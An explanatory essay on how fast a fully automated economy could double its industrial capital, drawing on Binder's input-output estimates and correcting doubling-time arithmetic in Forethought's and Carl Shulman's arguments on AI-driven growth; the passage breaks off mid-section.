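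Most of this reduction comes from oil and gas. Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and iron about one and a half times as much. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Copper is the most difficult of the major metals. The average grade of ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today, and halving the grade means processing twice as much rock. An economy ten times as large might need ore with 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, most copper no longer forms minerals that miners can separate from the rock, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most electrical uses, though motors and transformers would be somewhat larger.

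Oil would run short much sooner. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

If the economy ran entirely on electricity and equipment cost what is projected for 2030, its growth rate before lags would be 0.45 per year with solar power and four hours of batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power. Adding the same construction lags to the simple equation gives doubling times of 1.7 years for solar and 1.6 years for nuclear. Both are probably too short, because four hours of batteries would not keep factories running through the night, and reactors take much longer to build than the six months assumed for structures.

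### Are other countries similar?

Binder repeats the calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, assuming free labour, current working hours and no construction lag. Excluding Britain and Ireland, the growth rate averages 0.54 a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.3 years. It ranges from 0.39 for Germany (1.8 years) to 0.68 for France (1.0 years). An average construction lag of 0.3 years would add about two and a half months to each doubling time.

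The United States also comes out at 0.54, slightly below the 0.61 in the detailed calculation, because the OECD data have only 45 sectors, too few to show all the differences between industries that can multiply quickly and those that can't. The other countries' rates would probably rise by a similar proportion with finer data.

Britain's figure of 0.92 and Ireland's of 1.14 are too high to believe. Binder attributes the British result to faulty data on capital. In Ireland, multinationals report profits earned elsewhere, which makes output look far too large for the country's factories.

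The comparison does not include China, which has by far the largest manufacturing industry.

### How much does consumption slow growth?

People would consume some of the output. Binder estimates how much with the Ramsey model, the standard economic account of how a society should divide output between consumption now and investment for later. In this model,

g = (G − ρ) / η,

where G is the maximum growth rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is much smaller than G, the reinvested share s is about 1/η. Estimates of η are mostly between 1 and 2, so people would reinvest at least half of net output. They would reinvest less if they discounted the future heavily, for example because they expected a catastrophe.

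Binder's illustration lowers the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, so the economy doubles every 2.2 years. The simple equation gives the same growth rate if owners reinvest half of net output.

In Binder's later article, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, nearly twice the 10.5 months it would take without consumption, lags or costlier mining and energy. Including lags and costlier mining and energy brings the figure to about 26 months.

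Competition might keep reinvestment high. Suppose two countries start at the same size, and each could grow at 0.8 per year if it reinvested everything. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. This gives rival governments and companies a reason to invest, but Binder doesn't estimate how much they would invest.

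### Why does the first doubling take longer?

All these growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of sectors. Today's American economy produces far too few machines and metals, as a comparison with the fastest-growing mix shows:

| Sector | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
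| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

These shares use today's prices, which would change as the economy did.

Binder models the transition with a simpler, 71-sector version of the American data. A planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and which sectors to expand, while people keep consuming as much as they do today. No sector can produce more than its installed capital allows.

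The planner expands machinery and metals first, and both double within months. Energy is slower because power stations and oil and gas wells need a lot of capital, and because energy is already a large part of the economy. Binder takes energy as the best single measure of the economy's size because every other sector uses it. With round-the-clock operation and no construction lag, energy output takes 2.4 years to double, 1.4 years to double again and 1.1 years to double a third time. By then it is growing at almost the maximum rate in the 71-sector model, about one doubling a year.

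A construction lag delays the first doubling much more than it slows steady growth. During steady growth, a half-year lag would lengthen the doubling time in this model by less than four months, but it delays the first doubling of energy output by about 20 months, from 2.4 to 4.1 years.

The delay is so long because each round of construction depends on the one before. Machine shops have to open before they can make the equipment for new steelworks, and the steelworks have to open before they can supply enough steel for power stations. The lag adds half a year to each round, and the total delay is equivalent to more than three lags in a row. Part of the delay comes from assuming that nothing is under construction at the start, so no new plant opens for the first six months.

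The time to the first and second doublings of energy output also depends on how much of GDP goes into investment, including replacements:

| Maximum share of GDP invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 70% | 2.4 and 3.8 years | 4.1 and 6.0 years | 5.6 and 7.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 and 4.5 years | 4.3 and 6.6 years | 5.8 and 8.4 years |
| 30% | 3.8 and 6.6 years | 5.3 and 8.5 years | 6.7 and over 10 years |

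Investing more than about 70% of GDP doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Running plants for longer hours helps a great deal. If plants kept their current hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even without a construction lag.

In Binder's model, converting existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion worth of fixed assets, but most of them are still producing things that people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for making steel.

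The doubling time is not very sensitive to how much investors put in at the beginning. In a simpler model, they divert part of GDP each year into a separate self-reproducing industrial base, which reinvests all its own output. Total output doubles in about five years if they divert 13% of GDP, roughly the share that goes into physical capital today, and in about twelve years if they divert only 0.1%. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only about seven years because the new base soon grows mainly from its own output.

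The transition could start late if investors hesitated or if the first robot construction crews were slow. But an economy on the verge of full automation would probably already be building more machines and power stations.

### How reliable are these estimates?

Assuming fixed recipes probably makes the estimated growth rates too low, because today's factories use expensive, durable machines to save labour, and an economy with cheap labour could produce the same goods with less capital. But the calculation also assumes that the United States could make everything it now imports, using the recipes of American firms in the same sector. Those recipes may be a poor guide to the cost of products that American industry hardly makes.

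A broad sector can also hide a bottleneck. The American table has a single sector for semiconductors, so plants that make simple components stand in for those that make the most advanced processors. On a steady path, the economy could compensate for slow chip factories by starting more of them, but that would not help much during the first doubling.

The tables use dollars as a stand-in for physical quantities, which causes errors when buyers pay different prices for the same thing. Suppose an aluminium smelter pays 4 cents for a kilowatt-hour and an office pays 12 cents. A dollar then buys the smelter three times as much electricity, but the calculation assumes it buys both the same amount, so it underestimates how much power an economy full of smelters would need. Dollar figures can also be badly misleading when output and capital are in different places, as in Ireland.

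The capital data may be a larger problem. American statisticians subtract depreciation when they value capital, so a ten-year-old lathe might count as half a lathe even if it cuts metal as fast as a new one, but building an equal plant would take a whole lathe. The official figures could therefore make the payback time too short. But when machines keep working at full speed, a young, fast-growing economy needs to replace fewer of them than Binder allows for, which would offset some of the error.

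Binder has already revised the calculation once. In May 2026, new assumptions about robots and computing lowered the growth rates moderately.

The most important assumption is full automation. In an introduction to Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, the forum writer Vasco Grilo comments that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the calculation starts from machines that can already do all the work. Binder acknowledges that full automation may not happen, but argues that whether it does is a question about technology, not economics.

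Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from growth theory. They find that automating all production would greatly raise the growth rate even if machines did no research, but automating research alone might not.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a reason to doubt that automation will be complete soon enough. They find that automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve much faster than people do. The tasks people still do are "weak links" that limit total output, however well machines do the rest.

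Binder expects people to move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, but that would be easier for some tasks than for others. Former warehouse workers could learn to inspect welds fairly quickly, while training enough people to repair the machines that make advanced chips could take years.

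## What is gained by shortening one of the two?

A tenfold cut in payback time makes an industry grow much less than ten times as fast if the construction lag stays the same. With the lag L fixed at one year, cutting the payback time P from a year to a tenth of a year makes the industry grow about three times as fast, shortening its doubling time T from 1.22 years to 0.40. The gain is limited because the share of plants that are working, rather than still under construction, falls from 57% to 17%.

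The improvement in payback time also makes the lag more worth cutting:

| Doubling time | L = 1 year | L = 0.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| P = 1 year | 1.22 years | 0.76 years |
| P = 0.1 years | 0.40 years | 0.12 years |

Cutting the construction lag tenfold shortens the doubling time by a factor of 1.6 if the payback time is a year, and by a factor of more than three if the payback time is a tenth of a year.

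### How much is it worth paying for speed?

Builders can often shorten the lag by using more goods, such as extra cranes or spare machines, but this lengthens the payback time. Suppose a faster method cuts the lag by D years and needs c times as many goods. In the growth equation, gP × e^(gL) = 1, P becomes cP and L becomes L − D. At the old growth rate, this multiplies the left side by c × e^(−gD). If that factor is less than 1, g has to rise to bring the left side back to 1. The faster method therefore speeds up growth whenever

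c < e^(gD), or equivalently c < 2^(D/T).

If the economy doubles every year, it will have 41% more goods in six months than it has now. It is therefore worth using up to 41% more materials and machines to save six months.

For example, an industry with a one-year lag and a payback time of 0.72 years doubles every year. If a new method halves the lag but takes 20% more goods, the doubling time falls to 10.6 months. If it takes 41% more goods, the doubling time stays at one year, and if it takes 60% more, the doubling time rises to 13.2 months.

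The same rule works for an investor today, with the interest rate in place of g:

| Time saved | Extra goods worth using at 5% interest | Economy doubles every 2 years | Every year | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4% | 3% | 6% | 26% |
| 3 months | 1.3% | 9% | 19% | 100% |
| 6 months | 2.5% | 19% | 41% | 300% |
| 1 year | 5% | 41% | 100% | 1,500% |

At 5% interest, building slowly and cheaply usually makes sense, except for companies that expect to lose a lot by opening late. xAI, for example, built its Colossus data centre in a fraction of the one to two years that Epoch AI considers typical.

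Even in an economy that doubles every year, some ways of saving time use too much energy. By the figures Binder uses, making a kilogram of aluminium takes about 76 megajoules, and flying it 5,000 kilometres takes about 32 megajoules more than sending it by sea. Flying therefore raises the energy required by 42%, which is worthwhile only if it saves at least six months, and a cargo ship makes the whole trip in less time than that.

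### Cheaper machines that wear out sooner

Fast growth also favours lighter, less durable capital. Suppose a factory building contains 100 truckloads of goods and loses 3% of them to wear each year. An architect offers a design that needs only 50 truckloads but wears out at 19% a year:

| Truckloads | Durable building | Light building |
|---|---|---|
| Goods in the building | 100 | 50 |
| Wear per year | 3 | 9.5 |
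| Wear plus 5% interest | 8 | 12 |
| Wear plus enough growth to double every year | 72 | 44 |

At today's interest rates, a durable building is cheaper than a light one because wear is a large part of the cost. When capital doubles every year, nearly all the cost comes from putting up new buildings, so the light building is much cheaper even though it lasts only a few years.

The wear figures in this example follow the model in the third part of Binder's series. Dividing the goods in a building by φ multiplies the truckloads lost to wear each year by φⁿ. To find n, Binder assumes that firms already choose the cheapest designs at today's interest rate. If r is the interest rate and d is today's rate of wear, the yearly cost of a design is proportional to

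r/φ + dφⁿ,

which is lowest when φ^(n+1) = r/(nd). Today's design has φ = 1, so n = r/d. For the building, that is 0.05/0.03, or 1.67.

In a growing economy, g replaces r in the formula. With one doubling a year, the best building under the formula uses a little over a third of the usual goods. For a machine that wears out at 15% a year, the figure is about a seventh. Binder rejects such results as implausible. The model's wear curve is based on designs that firms use today, and a machine with a seventh of the usual metal is far outside that range.

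Binder therefore sets a limit on the saving for each kind of capital. These limits are guesses by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which listed the main components of each good and judged, without measurements, how much lighter engineers could make them. Binder considers the individual limits rough but trusts the overall result more, because most kinds of capital have a core that engineers can't shrink. With these limits, the maximum growth rate rises from 0.68 to a little under 0.85 per year. About half of the gain comes from lighter non-residential buildings.

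### Other changes to production methods

Lighter capital is one of several changes that Binder thinks a fully automated economy could make without new technology.

Automated firms would not need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Binder is most confident about this change, although some details are rough, such as the assumption that factories and vehicles would need 10% less capital without the parts built for human occupants.

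**Better management.** In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of this gap, because studies attribute roughly that share to management, research, software and workers' education. It is unclear how much this would help, because if the best plants mainly save labour, copying them would hardly speed up an economy where labour is already cheap.

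If labour cost 8% of what it does now, many firms would do better with more workers and less equipment. Binder estimates this effect with a standard economic formula, but the evidence behind the formula comes from small changes in wages, and here the cost of labour falls by more than 90%.

Old production methods give more direct evidence. With free labour, the maximum growth rate implied by American input-output tables has more than halved since 1947, as manufacturers replaced workers with machines. Binder matched 97 of the 398 sectors to older tables and had a computer choose the best method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. A sector that uses the 1972 method for aluminium must also use 1972 methods of construction. The methods for robots and computing always come from 2017. The computer mostly chose the oldest methods for heavy industrial goods and 1987 methods for machinery.

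| Production methods | g | T |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12.2 months |
| 2017 methods, no facilities for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Same, plus better management, lighter capital and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 months |
| Best of five years for the most comparable goods, no facilities for people | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Best of five years for all 97 sectors, plus better management and lighter capital | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 months |

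All these rates include construction lags. Binder's central estimate is between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months, if owners reinvest everything. Of the figures that use old methods, 1.12 is the best supported, because it compares goods in tonnes and kilowatt-hours and the only change it adds is removing facilities for people. The higher figures in the last row compare some goods by their inflation-adjusted value, which is a poor guide when the goods have changed. Binder also did not recalculate how much harder mining would become with these methods.

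As the payback time gets shorter, the construction lag cancels a larger share of each further gain in growth. Without lags, removing facilities for people gives a growth rate of 1.15 per year, so the payback time is 0.87 years. With lags, the rate falls to 0.88, which matches the growth equation for an average lag of 0.3 years. If the lag stays at 0.3 years, raising the rate to 1.84 requires a payback time of about 0.31 years. Shortening the payback time that much would make growth 2.8 times as fast without a lag, but it only doubles growth with the lag.

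The estimates also assume that industry keeps burning fossil fuels. Electrification would slow growth, mainly because solar power has a long payback time. The fourth part of the series discusses possible ways to shorten it.

### A solar grid that pays back in ten days

Today's solar panels contain enough glass and metal to survive outdoors for decades, but Binder designs a system that only has to last a year. The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. It rolls out across the ground like the sheeting farmers put over crops, and steel staples hold it down. Its two light-absorbing layers are made of perovskites, crystals that can absorb sunlight in films half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

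At a sunny site, a square metre of solar panel delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night. Making it takes about 4 megajoules, so the panel alone returns that energy in a little over a day. Most of the energy needed to build a full system goes into the equipment that delivers the power. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the payback time is 10.4 days: 1.8 for the panels, 2.0 for the batteries, and 6.6 for the cables, converters and line.

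If energy were the only limit and there were no lags, a payback time of 10.4 days would allow a growth rate of 35 per year. The average lag of 2.4 days lowers that limit to 29 per year, a doubling time of nearly nine days. The lag is this short because Binder assumes that the factories are next to one another, that robots do the work, and that each step starts as soon as its materials are ready. Much of it is spent waiting for sunrise, since a panel laid in the evening produces nothing until morning.

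The factories take energy to build too. Using the earlier formula for factories in a growing industry, with g per day, the payback time becomes

P = 10.4 × (1 + 14.8g),

where 14.8 days is the average time a factory takes to process as much energy as went into building it. With no lag, g = 1/P, which gives 0.054 per day and a doubling time of 13 days. Aluminium smelters account for about 30% of the factories' contribution. Including the time it takes to build the factories raises the doubling time to about 16 days.

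Binder compares four designs:

| Design | Energy payback time | Average lag | Fastest doubling, factories free | Fastest doubling, factories included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to users, no batteries | 1.7 days | 1.8 days | 2.3 days | 9.2 days |
| Next to users, batteries | 4.3 days | 2.7 days | 4.7 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no batteries | 12.3 days | 2.1 days | 9.7 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, batteries | 10.4 days | 2.4 days | 8.7 days | 16 days |

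The simplest design has one-sixth the payback time of the design with batteries and a long line, but it doubles less than twice as fast once the calculation includes the factories. Over long distances, batteries save energy because they let the line carry steady power. A line without batteries has to carry the midday peak, which takes about 2.5 times as much aluminium.

The design also uses more goods where this saves time. Modern power converters use silicon carbide switches, but the crystals grow too slowly for an industry that doubles in weeks. Binder uses ordinary silicon, which is quicker to make but requires an iron core 2.7 times as heavy. When the doubling time is 16 days, even flying aluminium 5,000 kilometres is worthwhile if it saves more than about eight days.

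Nobody has built such a system. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody makes them at the necessary scale. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and letting it rust again. They depend on a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours but would have to last a year. At around 100 terawatts, about five and a half times the world's present power use, the panels would need more caesium and iodine than current reserves contain. Growing from today's power use to that level would take about 40 days at one doubling every 16 days. Seawater could supply iodine, but the panels would probably need a different recipe to avoid caesium.

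The factories are the most speculative part. Claude estimated how light they could be and how quickly robots could build them, which gave construction times of two to three weeks for most plants and up to five weeks for the hottest. By comparison, Tesla took nine or ten months from breaking ground in Shanghai to production. If the solar factories took six months to build and used energy evenly over that time, the doubling time would rise from 16 days to about 33. If the factories were heavier, so that the system needed as much capital per unit of output as today's industry, it would take 32 days to double even without any lags.

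These limits apply only to the energy supply. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains. Even with free energy, an economy that used today's methods for everything else would take at least five and a half months to double.

### Do smaller machines reproduce faster?

Making the machines smaller also shortens the payback time. If a lathe is a fifth of the usual size in every direction and its cutting tool moves at the usual speed, each cut is a fifth as long and takes a fifth of the time. The lathe weighs 1/125 as much and cuts 1/25 as much metal per hour, so it cuts its own weight in metal five times as fast.

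In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman proposes the Autofac, a metal shed one metre across that contains a small robot, a lathe, a milling machine and other tools, all at about a fifth of normal size. A machinist would need about a year to build a full-size machine shop. Feynman divides that year by five for the smaller scale and by four because the robot never rests, then doubles the result because the robot is clumsy, which gives about five weeks. If each Autofac finishes one copy every five weeks, there will be about a thousand after one year and a billion after three.

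Autofacs would build larger versions of themselves to make full-size goods. Feynman argues that they should do this only at the end, because larger machines reproduce more slowly.

Living things also show that small machines can reproduce quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double its mass in less than two days, and one species of bacterium can double in under ten minutes. It uses these times to indicate how fast industry might eventually grow. But duckweed doesn't have to make steel or electric motors. Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

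The five-week figure leaves out several things that don't shrink. Feynman lists ovens and electric motors, but the largest exception is steelmaking. Small batches of molten steel lose heat too quickly, so Feynman guesses that a steelworks has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time, enough to supply 15,000 Autofacs. In the earlier example of steelworks and machine shops, making the shops five times as productive would cut the whole economy's payback time only from 0.7 years to 0.3, because the steelworks would stay the same.

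Each Autofac also needs about a kilogram of imported parts, including its electronics. These parts are only 2% of the weight of its inputs, but a commenter on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* argues that weight is the wrong measure because they take most of the effort to make. Feynman agrees that they are far more valuable per kilogram than steel. A billion Autofacs would need a billion sets of electronics, so Autofacs could multiply only as fast as the chip industry could supply those sets.

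Readers raise other problems with the tools. Modern machine shops cut steel with carbide bits, which an Autofac could not make. Feynman would use hardened steel instead, as machinists once did, but one reader objects that replacing specialised materials with simpler ones makes the whole system less efficient. Another asks whether each generation would be less precise than the last. Feynman has a good answer, because toolmakers between about 1750 and 1840 worked out how to make precise tools with less precise ones.

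Energy may be a harder limit than any of these. An Autofac uses 3 kilowatts continuously, so making a 50-kilogram copy over five weeks takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours, about fourteen times the energy needed to make the same weight of steel. Feynman plans to use wind turbines. If the power came instead from solar farms like today's, the energy supply would take at least about 13 months to double, however quickly the Autofacs could copy themselves.

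## Where do AI growth arguments run the two together?

In several published arguments about AI-driven growth, the physical payback time, P, is used as the doubling time. This leaves out two effects. New machines start producing before the payback time is over, which shortens the doubling time to 0.693P, and plants take time to build, which lengthens it again. The two effects cancel when the construction lag is about half the payback time, so some of these arguments are nearly right. The percentage error grows as the payback time falls further below twice the lag.

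### Dividing capital by output

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought reason that if a $1 billion factory produces $1 billion of value a year, the stock of capital could double in a year. By their figures, American manufacturing used $5.4 billion of physical capital to add $2.6 billion of value in 2022. Dividing the capital by the annual value added gives 2.1 years, so they conclude that self-replicating robots could double in about two years.

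Both dollar figures should be in trillions, but this doesn't affect the ratio. A table in the same appendix also inverts the formula, defining the doubling time as value added divided by capital, which comes to 0.48. That is the growth rate per year that these factories would reach without a construction lag, since g = 1/P.

The 2.1-year figure is really an estimate of the payback time P. Without a lag, the doubling time would be 1.4 years. An average lag of six months raises it to about 1.75 years, and a lag of one year raises it to 2.0, almost exactly Forethought's figure.

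The ratio leaves out suppliers and wear, but it comes fairly close to the 1.6 years implied by *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, which accounts for the whole supply chain.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their estimate. They note that it ignores labour costs, but expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh them. They also note that AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They mention that complex factories often take more than a year to build, but consider this a small factor because very ambitious projects take less. They conclude that the doubling time is roughly one year or less.

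Better management would shorten the payback time, but it wouldn't necessarily shorten construction by the same factor:

| Gain from AI management | P | T, no lag | T, lag of 0.3 years | T, lag of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| Twofold | 1.0 years | 0.7 years | 0.9 years | 1.25 years |
| Fourfold | 0.5 years | 0.4 years | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |

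A one-year lag adds about six months to the doubling time in every row. That is a fairly small proportional increase in the first row, but it more than doubles the figure in the last. Forethought's conclusion holds if plants open quickly. With a one-year lag, the doubling times in the last two rows are 10 to 15 months.

The research note's summary says that physical infrastructure could "self-replicate about once per year" and treats this as a one-year doubling time. If the quoted phrase means that the physical payback time P is one year, capital doubles in 0.69 years without a construction lag and in 1.22 years with a one-year lag.

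### Do factories have to be built in weeks?

In Forethought's other estimate, humanoid robots suddenly appear and start copying themselves. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as the average worker would earn six times as much, or $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months, which Davidson and Hadshar take as a first estimate of the doubling time. This payback time is measured in wages, so it is only a rough guide to P.

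They reject the five-month estimate as too simple, partly because new factories now take one to two years to build. They say that doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks, about 50 times as fast as today. This assumes that an industry can't double faster than it can build a plant.

If P is five months, builders use goods at a steady rate, and a factory takes five months to build, the industry doubles every five months. Building a factory in that time would be difficult, but it would require construction to be only two to five times as fast as today, not fifty times.

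Industrial capital could double every five months even if factories took a full year to build, but the payback time would have to be about twelve weeks, or about six weeks if all the goods needed for construction went in on the first day.

If the payback time stays at five months and construction takes one to two years, industrial capital doubles in 9 to 13 months when all the goods are committed on the first day, and in 7 to 9.5 months when builders use them gradually. Davidson and Hadshar first raise their estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year or less because AI would replace the human thinking that goes into making a robot. Their final figure is therefore reasonable, even though the argument about factories built in weeks is wrong.

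The main text puts the initial doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The appendix also mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. This is weak evidence about self-reproduction, because the rest of the economy supplied the materials and machines for all three.

### Can cheaper robots double in less than a second?

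Construction lag affects Forethought's estimates of how fast growth could eventually get much more. Davidson and Hadshar assume that the growth rate doubles whenever robots become twice as easy to make. This is true only without a lag. If the payback time P and the lag L are both one year, halving P raises the growth rate by about 50%.

One estimate of how much cheaper robots could get uses experience curves, which relate a product's cost to how much of it people have made. Across the economy, cumulative production has to double about three times for costs to halve. For robots, the estimate uses a range of one to five doublings.

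Davidson and Hadshar then ask how many robots the Earth could power. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each needed 100 watts, like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them, a billion times as many. Davidson and Hadshar divide a one-year doubling time by the factor by which this expansion would reduce costs.

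The last column below repeats the calculation with an average construction lag that stays at 0.3 years:

| Doublings of production needed to halve costs | Fall in cost | Forethought's doubling time | Doubling time with the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 100-fold | A few days | 32 days |
| 3 | 1,000-fold | A few hours | 18 days |
| 1 | A billion-fold | Less than a second | 4.6 days |

So much technological change would probably alter the lag. But cheaper robots don't make concrete harden faster, so the cost curves alone can't justify doubling times of hours or seconds. Davidson and Hadshar use the calculation to argue that doubling times of days or weeks are possible, without relying on those shorter figures. The corrected results range from less than a week to about a month.

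Davidson also discusses the case for weekly doubling times in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* Doubling every week requires a payback time of ten days with no lag, five days with a one-week lag, and about twelve hours with a 30-day lag.

### Chips and robots that earn wages

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, had made a similar argument in two long interviews. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he asked how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce an equal set. This is a good definition of the payback time P for a whole industrial base, but Shulman called it the doubling time.

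In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024), Shulman began with wages, using the example of an H100 chip that costs about $30,000 and does work worth $100 an hour. The chip would earn back its price in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days. Shulman said this suggested a very short doubling time if people could keep buying chips at that price.

Chips could not multiply as fast as they earn back their price, because someone would have to build more chip factories. Shulman recognised this and looked at TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips. In 2022 it had revenue of about $70 billion and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. If one year's customers had to pay for all of that plant and equipment on top of the usual price, chips would cost about 2.4 times as much. An H100 would then take a month to earn its price, which is still very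 quick.

This corrects the cost of the factories but leaves out the time it takes to build them. New chip factories have taken nearly two years on average from the start of construction to first production, so one year is a plausible average lag:

| Payback time of a chip | T, no lag | T, lag of 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 days | 9 days | 3.4 months |
| 30 days | 3 weeks | 4.5 months |

Factory costs make chips 2.4 times as expensive, but this hardly changes the doubling time once the calculation includes the lag. Doubling still takes months, rather than days or weeks.

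In his interview with Patel, Shulman describes a $50,000 robot that replaces factory workers and produces a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year. At $300,000 a year, the payback time is two months. The doubling time is then about six weeks with no construction lag, three months with a three-month lag and six months with a one-year lag. All three figures are consistent with Shulman's conclusion that the robot industry could double in months.

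Patel objected that Shulman's wage-based return was a financial one, and Shulman agreed that financial and physical returns would diverge. He used wages only as a starting point and went on to consider raw materials, robot time and factories.

The lag is a bigger problem for the first wave of robots. Shulman suggested converting the car industry, which makes enough machinery by weight for a billion human-sized robots a year, and expected robots to outproduce human manual labor in less than a year. A billion robots working around the clock would work about as many hours as four billion people working 40 hours a week. But if converting a car plant takes six to ten months, as Denain and Rivière estimate, and making a billion robots takes another year, the first wave takes at least a year and a half.

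Conversion would give the robot industry a large head start, but it would not shorten later doublings. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* shows that outside investment raises the amount of capital at every date but does not change its long-run growth rate.

### Paying for factories sooner

Shulman's most useful contribution is to correct for factory costs. A robot's price today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner expects to use the factory for about ten years. Shulman told Patel that if all of industry doubles in a year, the sales of that year's products have to cover the cost of a whole new factory instead of a tenth of one, so the capital cost rises tenfold. He expected larger scale, better technology and the removal of human labour costs to offset the increase.

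Without a construction lag, the increase would be about sevenfold. An industry that grows from 100 factories to 200 over a year has about 144 on average, so the output of 144 factories has to cover 100 new ones. A lag makes the increase larger because today's output has to cover the larger number of factories that will open later. The increase is almost exactly tenfold with an average lag of six months and about fourteenfold with a lag of one year. Shulman's tenfold figure therefore already allows for about six months of lag, although the argument doesn't mention any.

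*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* makes the same correction in its formula for factory costs, P = P₀ × (1 + gb), but treats construction lag separately.

Forethought uses Shulman's version to argue that a two-year doubling time is affordable. Factory costs would be five times as high as today, but a robot would produce "6X as much value" in two years as in five months. Two years is only 4.8 times as long as five months, so the robot's output would fall slightly short of covering the fivefold increase. However, factory costs should rise only about three and a half times if there is no construction lag, and about five times with a one-year lag. Forethought also counts the entire cost of a robot as factory costs, when much of it is materials and labour. A two-year doubling time is therefore easier to afford than Forethought's arithmetic suggests.

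### Solar panels

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the best solar panels in sunny deserts repay their energy in about two-thirds of a year. He noted that building panel factories quickly would lengthen the payback time, but he expected another tenfold improvement like those of the past 70 years. From this he derived a doubling time for energy of about one month.

A tenfold improvement would cut the payback time from two-thirds of a year to about 24 days. Energy supply could then double every 17 days if there were no lag. To double every month, the average lag could be at most 26 days, including the lag for the factories. With a lag of three months, the doubling time would be just under two months, and with a lag of one year, it would be about four months.

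The tenfold improvement is also uncertain. Shulman bases it on the fall in solar panel prices from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1. Much of the original price came from skilled labour and tiny production runs, so the fall doesn't show how much less energy a panel takes to make.

A one-month doubling time is physically possible if both the payback time and the lag fall to a few weeks. Binder's solar design, for example, has shorter times on paper. But Shulman gives a reason to expect only the payback time to fall.

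### Why organisms need no correction

Shulman and Forethought also point to living things. Some cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, double in as little as 12 hours, duckweed doubles in a couple of days, and rats can double in about six weeks. These doubling times are measured for whole populations, so they already include the time each organism takes to collect food and the time its offspring take to grow. They need no adjustment for lag.

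Fruit flies show how payback time and lag combine. According to Forethought, a fly takes seven days to develop from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If half the eggs are female, one pair produces enough eggs for another pair about every 29 minutes. Treating 29 minutes as the payback time and seven days as the lag gives a doubling time of 1.1 days, so the population doubles more than six times while an egg grows into an adult. Forethought's rough calculation also gives a doubling time of about one day.

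The 29 minutes are only part of the payback time, because an egg contains only a little of what an adult fly is made of and the larva has to find the rest. A laboratory fly population also grows on supplied food, while an industrial base would have to produce its own steel and electricity.

Organisms show that complex things can reproduce quickly, but not how quickly factories can. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that larger and more complicated organisms take longer to double, so an industrial economy might take years to double.

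Shulman replied that large animals grow slowly partly because food is scarce. Modern chickens with unlimited feed from farmers grow larger than wild adults in six weeks. He added that humans are also slow because every child has to spend years learning, whereas a new computer can run a copy of a trained AI immediately.

In Shulman's argument, more food shortens the payback time, and copying a trained mind removes a long lag. The argument therefore includes a lag for workers but not for buildings, which can't be copied the way a trained mind can.

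### "Another copy of itself"

Wiblin explained the idea to listeners by asking how long all the world's physical capital would take "to basically make another copy of itself". Later in the conversation, Wiblin summarised Shulman's view as a doubling time of perhaps a couple of months. The wording could refer to either P or L, and the answer depends on which one takes two months:

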